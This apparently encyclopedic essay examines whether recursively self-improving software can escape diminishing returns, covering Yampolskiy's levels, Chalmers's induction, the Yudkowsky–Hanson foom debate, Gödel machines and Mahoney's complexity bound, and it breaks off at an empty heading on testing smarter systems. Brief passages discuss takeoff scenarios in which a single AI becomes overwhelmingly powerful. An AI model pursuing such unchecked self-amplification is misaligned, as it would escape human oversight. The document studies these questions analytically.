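# Can recursively self-improving software escape diminishing returns, and what evidence could show it

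## Self-improving software, recursion and diminishing returns

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), a system improves itself and thereby becomes better at making the next improvement. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Programs that improve themselves more modestly, by tuning their own settings or choosing among versions of their own parts, are common. They usually gain a lot at first and then run into diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort or round of changes brings a smaller gain than the one before, until the gains almost stop.

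An ordinary optimiser uses the same method throughout, even as the easy gains run out. A recursive one would improve its method each round, which might or might not make up for the gains becoming harder to find. Whether it does matters mainly for forecasting. METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, studies recursive self-improvement to learn how capable AI systems will become and whether their progress will speed up. If recursive gains diminish as ordinary ones do, fast progress will continue to require more researchers and chips; otherwise, progress could speed up without adding either.

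### Three levels of self-improvement

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts self-improving software into three levels. At the lowest, self-modification, a program changes its own code without getting any better. Some computer viruses do this to evade detection software. Each copy has different code but does the same thing.

At the next level, self-improvement, one part of the system optimises another, and performance rises while the underlying method stays the same. A genetic algorithm, for instance, scores a population of candidate solutions against a fixed measure, keeps the best and recombines them. Yampolskiy expects returns to diminish quickly at this level because the search finds the "low-hanging fruit" early and is unlikely to make the algorithm fundamentally more capable.

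At the top level, recursive self-improvement (RSI), each version is better than its predecessor at producing the next version, and the process could completely replace the original algorithm several times. Yampolskiy recorded the hypothesis that such software would escape diminishing returns, but he knew of no working example. *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, his conference paper from the same year, points out that the levels are nested, since recursive improvement is a kind of improvement, which is a kind of modification. It also credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first concrete RSI algorithms, starting with a 1987 thesis that applied genetic programming (the evolution of programs by selection) to itself. This seems slightly at odds with the statement that no working RSI software existed. The most likely explanation is that an algorithm can have the recursive form without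 producing continued improvement.

Adding hardware does not count as self-improvement. Almost any program does better with extra memory or a faster processor, but a system that buys more memory of the same kind is no better at improving itself. Yampolskiy would, however, count engineering a faster type of memory. The distinction is harder to apply than to state, because a program on a bigger computer can also search for its next improvement faster. It then finds more improvements per day, but no more per unit of computation.

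### A compiler that optimises itself

An optimising compiler translates programmers' code into machine instructions and rearranges it to run faster. Since a compiler is a program, it can process its own code. In an example that Yampolskiy takes from Francis Heylighen, the first pass makes the compiler perhaps 20% more efficient, the second adds 3%, and after a few more it reaches a fixed point, where another pass changes nothing. These figures are illustrative and were not measured on a real compiler.

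Suppose efficiency means running time and a job takes the original compiler 100 seconds. The first pass cuts this by 20%, to 80 seconds, and the second cuts it by a further 3%, to 77.6. Even if the gains never reached zero and each were 15% of the one before (the ratio of 3 to 20), the time would never fall below about 77 seconds, and the first pass would account for 20 of the roughly 23 seconds saved.

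A compiler that compiles itself soon stops improving because it has a fixed set of optimisations. The first pass applies them wherever they fit. This may create a few new places to apply them, which the second pass uses, and soon none remain. The improved compiler applies the same optimisations faster, but to do better it would need one that no earlier version had, and recompiling doesn't produce new optimisations.

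So a program can work on its own code without being recursive in Yampolskiy's sense. To be recursive, it must make the part of itself that proposes and tests changes better at that job. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in physical or simulated worlds, similarly defines a loop as recursive only when a change also reaches the improvement process. Most of the work it reviews achieves self-improvement, but few of the systems make a recursive update. The compiler therefore illustrates how ordinary self-optimisation stalls, but not what a system that could add to its own stock would do.

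### What would count as escaping

Yampolskiy's statement of the hypothesis combines three claims: that a recursive system would keep making significant improvements, that these would grow over time, and that the process would be open-ended. Some of these claims could be true and others false, so it helps to name them separately.

Unending improvement is the weakest sense of escaping diminishing returns. Gains may shrink or slow down, but the total has no ceiling. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any given number, while gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 2. Both series show diminishing returns at every step, and after four rounds their totals are close, at 2.08 and 1.88. So one cannot tell from a short run of shrinking gains alone whether a process will hit a ceiling.

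Undiminished gains is a stronger claim: later rounds gain at least as much as earlier ones, on a stated scale.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the case in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute (the computing power used to train a model). The paper's test concerns the growth rate, which is the gain as a proportion of the level already reached. A program whose speed rises from 100 to 110, 120 and 130 gains ten units every round, and if it continued this way for ever it would satisfy both unending improvement and undiminished gains. But its growth rate falls from 10% to 9.1% to 8.3%, which the paper calls "fizzling out", even though the program would never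 stop improving.

Most writers use "intelligence explosion" to mean very rapid and accelerating growth in AI ability that AI itself drives. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They also warn that acceleration at one moment may not continue, since the feedback can weaken as the system grows.

### The scale of measurement

Yampolskiy left open whether to measure improvement "in absolute terms or as a percentage" of the system's current score. The choice can settle the verdict. Imagine a system that takes the same test after each round of improvement:

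| Round | Score (%) | Gain in points | Error rate (%) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | – | 50 | – |
| 2 | 75 | 25 | 25 | half |
| 3 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | half |

The system removes half of its remaining mistakes each time it improves, and could do so indefinitely. Measured by its score, though, it is stalling, because each gain is half the last and the score can never pass 100.

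Both columns are correct, and which one matters depends on the use. Half a point on the test makes very little difference to somebody who asks one question at a time, but a large difference on a task of a hundred steps in which any mistake causes the whole task to fail. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such tasks, and one that manages 99.5% finishes about 61%.

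Real measures of AI progress have the same ambiguity. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or more than nine halvings. If the original run had taken 100 hours, the first halving would have saved 50 hours and the ninth about 12 minutes. Returns therefore fell sharply in hours saved but stayed constant as a ratio, though the ratio doesn't measure how much more work the ninth halving took than the first. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a given level of ability requires, can also accelerate while ability does not, for example if ability has a hard ceiling.

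### Returns per round, per unit of effort and per unit of time

A round is one pass of proposing a change, testing it and keeping it if it works. Counting gains per round is natural for a program that rewrites itself, but it leaves out how much computation each round uses. If every round brings the same gain but uses twice as much computation as the last, the gain per unit of computation halves each round.

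The strictest recent definition of RSI, from Sunehag's *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), requires each successor to make a comparable further improvement with less work than the system that produced it used, or a larger improvement with the same resources, and requires this to continue down a chain of successors. Sunehag measures each improvement relative to the system that makes it, because a better system will often reach a fixed level of performance more easily, which does not show that the next step beyond its own level has become easier. Meeting this definition does not guarantee endless progress. If the first improvement takes 1,000 steps of computation, the computation needed for improvements of the same size can fall at most 999 times, because each reduction is at least one whole step. A longer chain has to move on to larger improvements or receive more information from outside.

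Returns per unit of time can rise while returns per unit of effort fall. Sunehag cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who used benchmark curves published by OpenAI to estimate how well groups of AI agents divide work. On one benchmark, four agents needed about twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as one agent to reach the same score, and sixteen needed about twice as many as four. Running agents in parallel may still produce the result sooner.

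The same can happen when machines take over work from people. Suppose a laboratory can supply 100 researcher-hours and 2,000 machine-hours a day, and the two kinds of work can overlap fully. One improvement needs 1,000 researcher-hours and 10,000 machine-hours, so it takes ten days, and the researchers are the limit. The next improvement, of equal size, needs 500 researcher-hours and 15,000 machine-hours, so it takes seven and a half days. Progress has accelerated in calendar time and returns per researcher-hour have risen, but returns to computation have diminished.

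The generation time is the time one round of the feedback loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Suppose that every round doubles a system's ability, so that only the generation time varies. If every round takes twelve months, growth is exponential. If each round takes half as long as the one before (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on), infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and ability reaches infinity at the end of that period. If the rounds take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (twelve divided by the number of the round), growth is faster than exponential, but ability never reaches infinity at any finite date.

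### What has changed since 2015, and what "RSI" now means

In 2015 work on self-improving software was entirely conceptual. Since then researchers have built AI agents that rewrite their own code, and AI does part of the work of AI research. *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, while people were still better at choosing goals. Yampolskiy called such mixtures of people and machines "indirect" recursive improvement, but doubted that they amounted to self-improvement if the human scientists themselves stayed the same.

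Now that there are real systems to argue about, people use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for different things. METR finds that some people, among them Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it whenever a model's abilities help to improve models. In that sense RSI is already here, and most technologies arguably have something like it. Computers, for example, help to design computers. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic means full automation, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people, and wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened yet. Usage varies even within Anthropic. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-author of the Anthropic piece, on a "maximalist" RSI, which is full automation, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories'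 productivity speeds up and the speedup compounds.

Full automation and strong feedback do not imply each other. AI systems could replace every human researcher, and progress could still slow because each new idea was harder to find than the last. Progress could also accelerate while a fixed number of people still chose the experiments. In 1965, Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from machines that design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues object that this does not follow if ideas become harder to find or if another input, such as compute or data, limits the feedback. They therefore avoid "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) as a technical term and ask how strong the feedback is.

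Yampolskiy uses the word in an older, narrower sense. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this sense to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s defined RSI as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance at some task. The definition does not specify how many people take part, how fast the process runs, or whether the added capacity is enough to offset the growing difficulty of further improvements.

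## The case that recursive improvement keeps paying off

Yampolskiy reported the hypothesis that recursive self-improvement (RSI) escapes diminishing returns because the system can repeatedly replace its whole algorithm instead of just tuning it.

Replacing an algorithm can speed up a program far more than tuning it. To sort a million items, a method that compares every item with every other needs about half a trillion comparisons, and careful tuning might make it run two or three times faster. Merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results, needs only about 20 million comparisons, or 25,000 times fewer. Merge sort can then be tuned too. A system that kept finding replacements like this could have one burst of fast improvement after another, even if each burst tailed off.

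A recursively self-improving system would have to keep finding fundamental improvements. In sorting, there are few to find, because no method that relies on comparing items can do much better than merge sort. Yampolskiy leaves open whether the same is true of intelligence in general. He suggests classifying recursive systems by the number of fundamental improvements they can make, and says some upper limit may apply to all of them.

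### Stating the hypothesis so that it could be wrong

Yampolskiy's hypothesis is hard to test because it is about "truly" recursive systems. Suppose a program rewrites its own improver (the part that proposes and tests changes), gets better at improving itself for five rounds and then stalls. A supporter of the hypothesis can say the program was never truly recursive. If stalling disqualifies a system, the hypothesis is true by definition and no experiment could count against it. Yampolskiy's definition encourages this reading because it requires each version to be better than the one before at producing the next, and a program stops meeting that requirement at about the point where it stalls.

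It is better to define recursion by how a system works and then measure what it achieves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term this way, counting a loop as recursive self-improvement (RSI) even if its gains quickly fade. The hypothesis then becomes the prediction that if a system changes the part of itself that produces improvements, while its hardware and human help stay fixed, later rounds will gain at least as much per unit of computation as earlier ones, measured on a scale chosen in advance.

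It is almost certainly false that all recursively self-improving software can escape diminishing returns, since a badly designed program can rewrite its improver without getting any better. A more plausible claim is that systems above some level of ability would escape them. But no evidence could refute this claim unless its defenders specify the level, because they could always attribute a failure to the system not being capable enough yet.

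In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy writes that the possibility of recursively self-improving software "remains unproven". He also doesn't know whether an advanced system would improve faster because it is more capable, or a new one would because it has more easy improvements left to make. Most people who argue that such software can escape diminishing returns try to show that the first effect is stronger.

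### Good's argument and Chalmers's induction

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design machines better than people can. But his premises only show that such a machine could design a better one. They don't show how much better the new machine would be, or whether it could make another improvement of the same size.

The philosopher David Chalmers made the repetition explicit in 2010 with an argument by mathematical induction. If a first system, AI0, can build a slightly more capable AI1, and every later system can do the same, then some system in the series will be superintelligent. As Yampolskiy notes, Chalmers was clear that the proof depends on the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design further systems.

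Suppose AI1 is 10% more intelligent than AI0. The proportionality thesis implies that the best system AI1 can design is 10% more intelligent than the best AI0 could design, which was AI1 itself. So AI2 is 10% more intelligent than AI1, and the same reasoning applies to every later system. Intelligence compounds, doubling about every seven generations and passing 100 times AI0's level by AI49.

Now suppose that only half of the designer's gain carries over to what it designs. AI1 is still 10% better than AI0, but AI2 is only 5% better than AI1, AI3 is 2.5% better than AI2, and so on. Every system succeeds in building a better one, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than AI0. Other shares give other results:

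| Share of the designer's gain that carries over | First four gains (%) | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3 | Never more than 1.21 times the start |
| 90% | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | Never more than 2.65 times the start |
| 100% | 10, 10, 10, 10 | Steady exponential growth |
| 110% | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3 | Growth that keeps speeding up |

The induction therefore needs more than a guarantee that each system can build a better one. Proportionality would be enough. Unending improvement, the weakest sense of escape, requires less. For example, if each generation's gain were 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence would grow without limit, but it would take more than 600 generations to double, which most people would call a stall.

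It is unclear whether the proportionality thesis is true, because a more intelligent system should be a better designer but also starts from a better design, which may be harder to improve. If a 10% better designer faces a problem that is 20% harder, it may gain less than its predecessor did. Chalmers's induction doesn't settle which effect is larger, because it takes the net effect as a premise.

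Chalmers noted that the properties people care about might not increase with the ability to design better software. A system could, for example, become much better at designing software but hardly any better at medicine. Yampolskiy observes that the induction would work equally well for any property that does increase with design ability, so it might lead to an "explosion of funniness".

### Yudkowsky's three trajectories

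In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the proportionality thesis as a question about returns on investment. He asks how much a system gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent, whether through more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms, and calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

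Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron could split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grew exponentially if the average number of new neutrons per neutron, *k*, was above one, and died away if it was below one. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was this slow only because some of the neutrons came from the later decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So two feedback loops with the same return per round can differ more than a thousandfold in speed. Yudkowsky does not present the reactor as evidence about AI.

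If *k* is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many search problems need exponentially more computation for each equal gain in performance, so an AI that invests *w* units of work might get back only the logarithm of *w*. With 1,000 units of work and logarithms to base 10, the return is 3 units. Reinvesting those 3 units raises the return to 3.0013, and reinvesting again adds less than a millionth of a unit. In that case, a million copies of a brilliant scientist would get only a little more done than one.

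A *k* slightly above one gives "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown no faster than roughly exponentially for many decades, even though it is full of clever people who reinvest what they discover. AI might join this process and gradually speed it up, with no single system mattering very much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

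Yudkowsky expects an "intelligence explosion", in which *k* is well above one and each round is short. An AI could rewrite its code or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. People have never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

Part of Yudkowsky's case is that steady growth would be a coincidence. The blog post *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares collecting the interest on a bond, which gives linear growth, with using it to buy more bonds, which gives exponential growth. So far, brains that stay about the same have produced roughly exponential technological progress. Yudkowsky thinks it would be strange for the curve to keep its shape once technology improves the minds that produce it. He expects the process to either slow to a stop or accelerate sharply, because only an "exactly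 right law of diminishing returns" would produce anything in between.

The table above gives this some support, since steady growth needs a share of exactly 100% and even 90% leads to a ceiling. But that result comes partly from using the same share in every generation. If the share started above 100% and slowly fell as improvements became harder to find, growth would speed up, stay fairly steady for a while and then slow down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also objects to treating exponential growth as a "knife-edge", because how unlikely it looks depends mostly on which family of equations one assumes.

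Readers of the blog post also objected. One noted that compound growth can happen at any speed, and the equation doesn't determine whether it is fast or slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a gentle takeoff when he also said that nobody could predict the trajectory mathematically. He replied that estimating the size of a target is easier than predicting a path, and that people could comfortably follow only a small part of the range of possible speeds. His reply is reasonable, but it is about how fast growth would be, not whether returns diminish. A process that doubles every century and one that doubles every hour would both fall outside the range people could comfortably follow, and neither has diminishing proportional returns.

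### Human evolution as evidence

Yudkowsky cites the evolution of the human brain as evidence that returns are high. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the last, evolution should have slowed down. Instead, *Australopithecus* took about 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, and *Homo erectus* took about 1.8 million to become *Homo sapiens*. He concedes that these markers are arbitrary and that nobody can say how much intelligence each step added. He claims only that the record of brain sizes, tools and campfires looks like a straight line or a mildly accelerating curve.

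He draws two further arguments from brain size. First, human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees', so human intelligence can't have needed exponential growth in hardware. Second, the brain grew as its "algorithms" improved, even though it now uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been worth little, a more efficient brain should have shrunk and done the same work with less energy. Its growth suggests that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable.

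He also uses a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so, where *N* is the population size. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and takes about 1,800 generations, while one with a 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance and takes about 18,000. So if the benefit of each new mutation had fallen steeply, the evolution of intelligence would have almost stopped.

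Yudkowsky then asks what would have happened if the brain had been doing the work of natural selection, and doing it better as it improved. If natural selection, which is blind, made steady progress under steady pressure, then a process that becomes more powerful as it makes progress should accelerate.

This is decent evidence against a fizzle in the range between apes and people, but weaker evidence about AI. Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger as our ancestors came to depend on it more for survival. Yudkowsky accepts this and says it could explain the apparent acceleration, in which case returns to selection were only constant. Small mental advantages may also have brought disproportionate gains in reproduction, for instance if people competed for the cleverest mates. And some of the human lead may come from one-time gains such as language, which let knowledge build up across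 generations.

The difficulty of engineering better minds could also change above the human level. Yudkowsky sees no reason for it to rise sharply at that point, and notes that human minds are poorly designed for many tasks, such as multiplying three-digit numbers. That suggests there is room for improvement. How quickly an AI could make these improvements depends on how hard minds are to engineer, and the fossil record provides little evidence about that.

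### Hanson's reply

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 debate between the two on their blog, along with later exchanges. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that develops tools for improving its own tools and plans to keep going until it can take over the world. He argued that such feedback is common because many tools help make other tools. Sometimes it makes a group of tools improve very quickly, but he said these "storms" usually die down soon, and no more than three in human history have permanently raised the growth rate of the world economy by much.

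Hanson's real-life example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of almost everyone else. But the team didn't become extraordinarily productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks this happened because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In his view, a small group with a few brilliant ideas soon needs something it can't produce alone.

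Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. The team improved its tools but not its brains, whereas an AI could improve the thing that does the inventing. This is a real difference, and one can check for it without knowing whether a project succeeded. But if people call a project "insufficiently recursive" only after it has stalled, the label has the same problem as Yampolskiy's "truly".

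In 2013 Hanson granted that the ability to redesign one's own mind would be new and could make a difference, but he thought it unlikely to be enough. Dozens of factors have affected growth over the last few million years, but overall growth rates have jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Unless economists' research on growth gave reason to think this factor was special, he expected it to behave like most of the others. Yudkowsky rejects this kind of reasoning because everyone picks a different set of past events to compare with. He would rather model the causes directly, while Hanson distrusts models built on concepts not yet tested on real cases.

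Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about who would pull ahead than about whether growth would be fast. In the book's summary of the debate, Kaj Sotala reports that Hanson gave less than a 1% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 10%, that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but across a whole economy and most likely through computer emulations of human brains. So his examples count against a small system improving rapidly on its own, but much less against the idea that AI as a whole could keep improving.

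### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about hypothetical systems, but Jürgen Schmidhuber had already specified one, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It runs one program that works on a task and another that searches for mathematical proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the machine's own code and hardware, what is known about its environment, and the reward it is meant to maximise. The proof searcher looks for a proof that making a certain change to the machine's code now would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone and searching further. When it finds one, the machine makes the change. The change can affect any part of the code, including the proof searcher, so the design is recursive in the strict sense.

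If the axioms are correct, the machine will never make a change that lowers its expected reward. It also won't make a small improvement when waiting for a better one would yield more reward, because the proof has to take that option into account. This is a strong guarantee about the quality of each change, but it sets no minimum rate of progress. A rewrite that saves one step in a billion qualifies if switching to it takes little enough computation. Proved gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on would satisfy the guarantee and compound to only about 21%. The machine could also run for centuries without finding a proof. Many useful changes may have no proof within reach, because engineers generally learn that a new method works by trying it, and because there are formal limits on what a system can prove about itself.

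Yampolskiy groups the Gödel machine with brute-force searches through possible programs, which work in theory but need far too much computation in practice. He describes an alternative system with enough scientific skill to engineer and test its own replacement. This approach gives up the theoretical guarantee but might find improvements in a reasonable time. In his view, the field's fundamental open problem was whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself.

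### Many small gains multiplied together

Large gains might be possible even if recursion doesn't help at all. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) lists about 30 places where an AI could improve, including its processors, training data, learning methods, code and the way it organises copies of itself. Turchin assumes that returns diminish quickly in each place, so that each yields only a twofold gain before levelling off. If the gains are independent, they multiply to a total gain of 2³⁰, or about a billionfold.

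Turchin's evidence that such gains multiply comes from computer chess. A chess program's search depth grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of positions it examines. Adding processors also brings diminishing returns, and a player's rating rises more slowly than search depth. Each kind of improvement therefore eventually adds almost nothing. But when researchers increased both the number of processors and their speed, the two effects multiplied.

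Two kinds of hardware improvement in one game are weak evidence that 30 different gains would multiply. The total also depends heavily on the assumptions. If only ten of the gains were independent, the product would be about 1,000 instead of a billion. If all 30 were independent but each brought a 20% improvement instead of a doubling, it would be about 240. Some of the items overlap, such as acquiring hardware and running more copies. Others, such as money and extra computers, are outside resources, not software improvements. Turchin also gives larger guesses for the individual gains, which multiply to about 10³³, but says this figure is not a meaningful prediction.

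His general point still holds despite these objections. A system can improve a lot by switching to a new kind of improvement whenever the old kind stops producing gains, and a 240-fold gain would still matter a great deal. But this does not escape diminishing returns in any of the three senses, because a fixed list of improvements, each with its own limit, also has an overall limit.

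## The case that recursive improvement stalls

A fixed list of improvements runs out, but a recursive system might keep adding to its list. Some computer scientists have looked for theorems showing that it would stall anyway. Other critics point to past attempts at self-improving software, which stalled, and to science itself, which seems to need ever more effort for the same amount of progress.

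A theorem could prove that there is a ceiling no system can pass, or only that improvement never ends but slows until each step takes too long to matter. Physics sets one such ceiling. Yampolskiy points out that software needs hardware, and that matter and energy limit how much any hardware can compute. So no physical system can improve for ever. But he thinks current systems are probably very far below this limit, which makes it little help in predicting the next few decades.

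### Mahoney's bound

The programmer Matt Mahoney tried to define recursive self-improvement exactly. His model, which Yampolskiy summarises, is an endless sequence of programs. Each program outputs the next when it receives a special input, and each does better than its predecessor at some fixed goal. Mahoney then worked out how much information the *n*th program can contain.

He measured this by algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record itself.

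To reproduce the *n*th program, one doesn't need its code. It is enough to have the first program, the number *n*, and a short loop that runs the first program to get the second, runs the second to get the third, and stops at the *n*th. The loop is practically the same length whatever *n* is, and writing *n* in binary takes about log₂ *n* digits. So:

complexity of program *n* ≤ complexity of program 1 + log₂ *n* + a small correction

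After a thousand rewrites, the program can contain only about 10 bits more than the original. After a million, it can contain about 20 bits more, or two to three letters of ordinary text, and each doubling of the number of rewrites adds one more bit. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that an RSI system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

The result proves only a slow rate, since log₂ *n* eventually passes any number. Yampolskiy also mentions a stronger claim that would impose a ceiling but is false: that no machine can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Peter de Blanc's counterexample, which McCabe (2008) quotes in a mailing-list post, is a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in the copy's memory. All its descendants are different, and only finitely many programs fall below any given level of complexity, so the descendants eventually exceed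 every level.

The descendants of de Blanc's machine grow more complex forever without getting better at anything. Adding random digits to a system likewise raises its complexity as fast as possible without making it more capable. The main weakness of the argument from Mahoney's bound is that a system can also become more capable without its algorithmic complexity increasing. In the essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a short program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. The winner might be extremely intricate and capable, but its algorithmic complexity is no higher than the program's, because the program completely describes it.

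AlphaGo Zero is a real example of ability growing in this way. The program started with no human games of Go and became far better than any human player after three days of playing against itself, as Yudkowsky describes in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). The trained network contains millions of numbers, but anyone with the training code, the rules of Go and the starting value of the random-number generator could in principle reproduce it, so by Mahoney's measure AlphaGo Zero learned next to nothing.

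The bound also assumes that no program in the sequence receives outside input. If a system reads a gigabyte of new data before writing its successor, the successor's description may have to include that gigabyte, and the derivation no longer works. Real AI systems read text, run experiments and talk to people. Yudkowsky doubts that a system needs such data to improve at mathematics, since a closed system with enough memory could imagine every possible observation and its own reaction to it. He thinks observations mainly help a system work out which of many possible worlds it is in. If so, the bound seriously limits a closed system's ability to learn which drugs cure a disease but hardly hinders its search for a faster way to sort.

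A blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, suggests that intelligence itself might grow slowly, by analogy with chess, where extra computation brings diminishing returns. If designing machines is like chess, intelligence might grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, reaching about *T* log *T* after time *T*. Between *T* = 100 and *T* = 1,000, such a system would become 15 times more intelligent, compared with ten times under linear growth. The post calls this plausible but says that nobody can know for sure. This would be a mild kind of stalling, because each year's absolute gain would still be slightly larger than the last, although the proportional growth rate would fall towards zero.

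### Can a program write a better solver than itself?

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof by contradiction that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program, R1, cannot solve a certain problem. If R1 rewrites itself and the new version solves the problem, R1 could solve it after all, because rewriting itself was one of the steps it took. This contradicts the assumption, so R1 cannot write such a version. *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), a mailing-list post, lists an informal version of the argument, in which an agent that could reliably produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.

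"Cannot solve" can mean either that R1 would never solve the problem, however long it ran, or that R1 cannot solve it within a given amount of time and memory. The argument is valid for the first meaning, but then it only rules out making an unsolvable problem solvable. Almost everyone who hopes for or worries about RSI has the second meaning in mind.

Suppose a program, R1, needs 1,000 hours to solve each problem and has a deadline of 100 hours per problem. In 500 hours it could write a better program, R2, that needs only 10 hours per problem. R1 would miss the first deadline either way, since writing R2 and running it takes 510 hours, but R2 would easily meet every later one. A hundred problems would take 100,000 hours if R1 solved them itself and 1,500 hours if it wrote R2 first. R2 is therefore a very large improvement, even though R1 could always have solved these problems eventually.

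*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* answers the related argument that a machine gains nothing by building a successor, because it could simulate any machine it can build. This would be true with unlimited time, but the successor may run much faster than the simulation. Yudkowsky says that assuming a maker must be as clever as what it makes is like concluding that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

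So the contradiction argument does not prove that performance within a budget has a ceiling or that improvement must be slow. A different result that Yampolskiy cites is a better reason for doubt. Computer scientists have proved that, for some hard problems, knowing the best solution to one version does not make it fundamentally easier to find the best solution to a slightly changed version. For example, a courier who knows the shortest route through 50 cities and then has to add one more still faces a problem of the same worst-case difficulty. The result matters less for a system that only needs good solutions, because inserting the new city into the old route will usually give a decent one.

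### Rice's theorem and Löb's theorem

A self-improving system has to decide which changes to accept, and Rice's theorem limits how certain it can be. Under the theorem, no procedure can determine for every program whether what it computes has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Being very intelligent would be such a property, so a system that searched through all possible programs could not have a perfect test for the intelligent ones.

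Yampolskiy accepts that this matters much less for programs designed for a purpose. The theorem also doesn't rule out tests with a time limit. A system can run a candidate for an hour to see whether it solves 1,000 chosen problems in that time, but the result doesn't guarantee how the candidate will do on problems it wasn't given. Restricting the kind of system also helps. Wang's *A Theoretical Baseline of Recursive Self-improvement* defines a narrow class of RSI systems and shows that one of them is computable.

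Löb's theorem applies to systems that rely on proof, such as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. It implies that a consistent formal system powerful enough to do arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Suppose such a machine is to build a successor that will act on its own proofs. To be sure that this is safe, the machine would have to prove that the successor's proofs are reliable. If the successor uses the same axioms, the machine would have to prove its own reliability, which it can't do. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the last.

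The theorem blocks only general trust in an equally powerful successor, and only for a system that requires proof. The machine can still prove particular facts, for example that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps. A system can also avoid the obstacle by testing its successor and accepting some risk. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later AI agent named after Schmidhuber's design, does this by using benchmark results to judge changes to its code, as *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes.

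Yampolskiy mentions another difficulty for such systems, the procrastination paradox. If making an improvement tomorrow is as good as making it today, a system may put it off every day and never make it. But the paradox depends on delay having no downside, and most systems would get less done by running the slower version for another day.

None of these results limits how capable a self-improving system can become. Rice's and Löb's theorems show that such a system can't have a complete guarantee that its changes are good, but human engineers have never had one either.

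### Testing a system that is smarter than the tester

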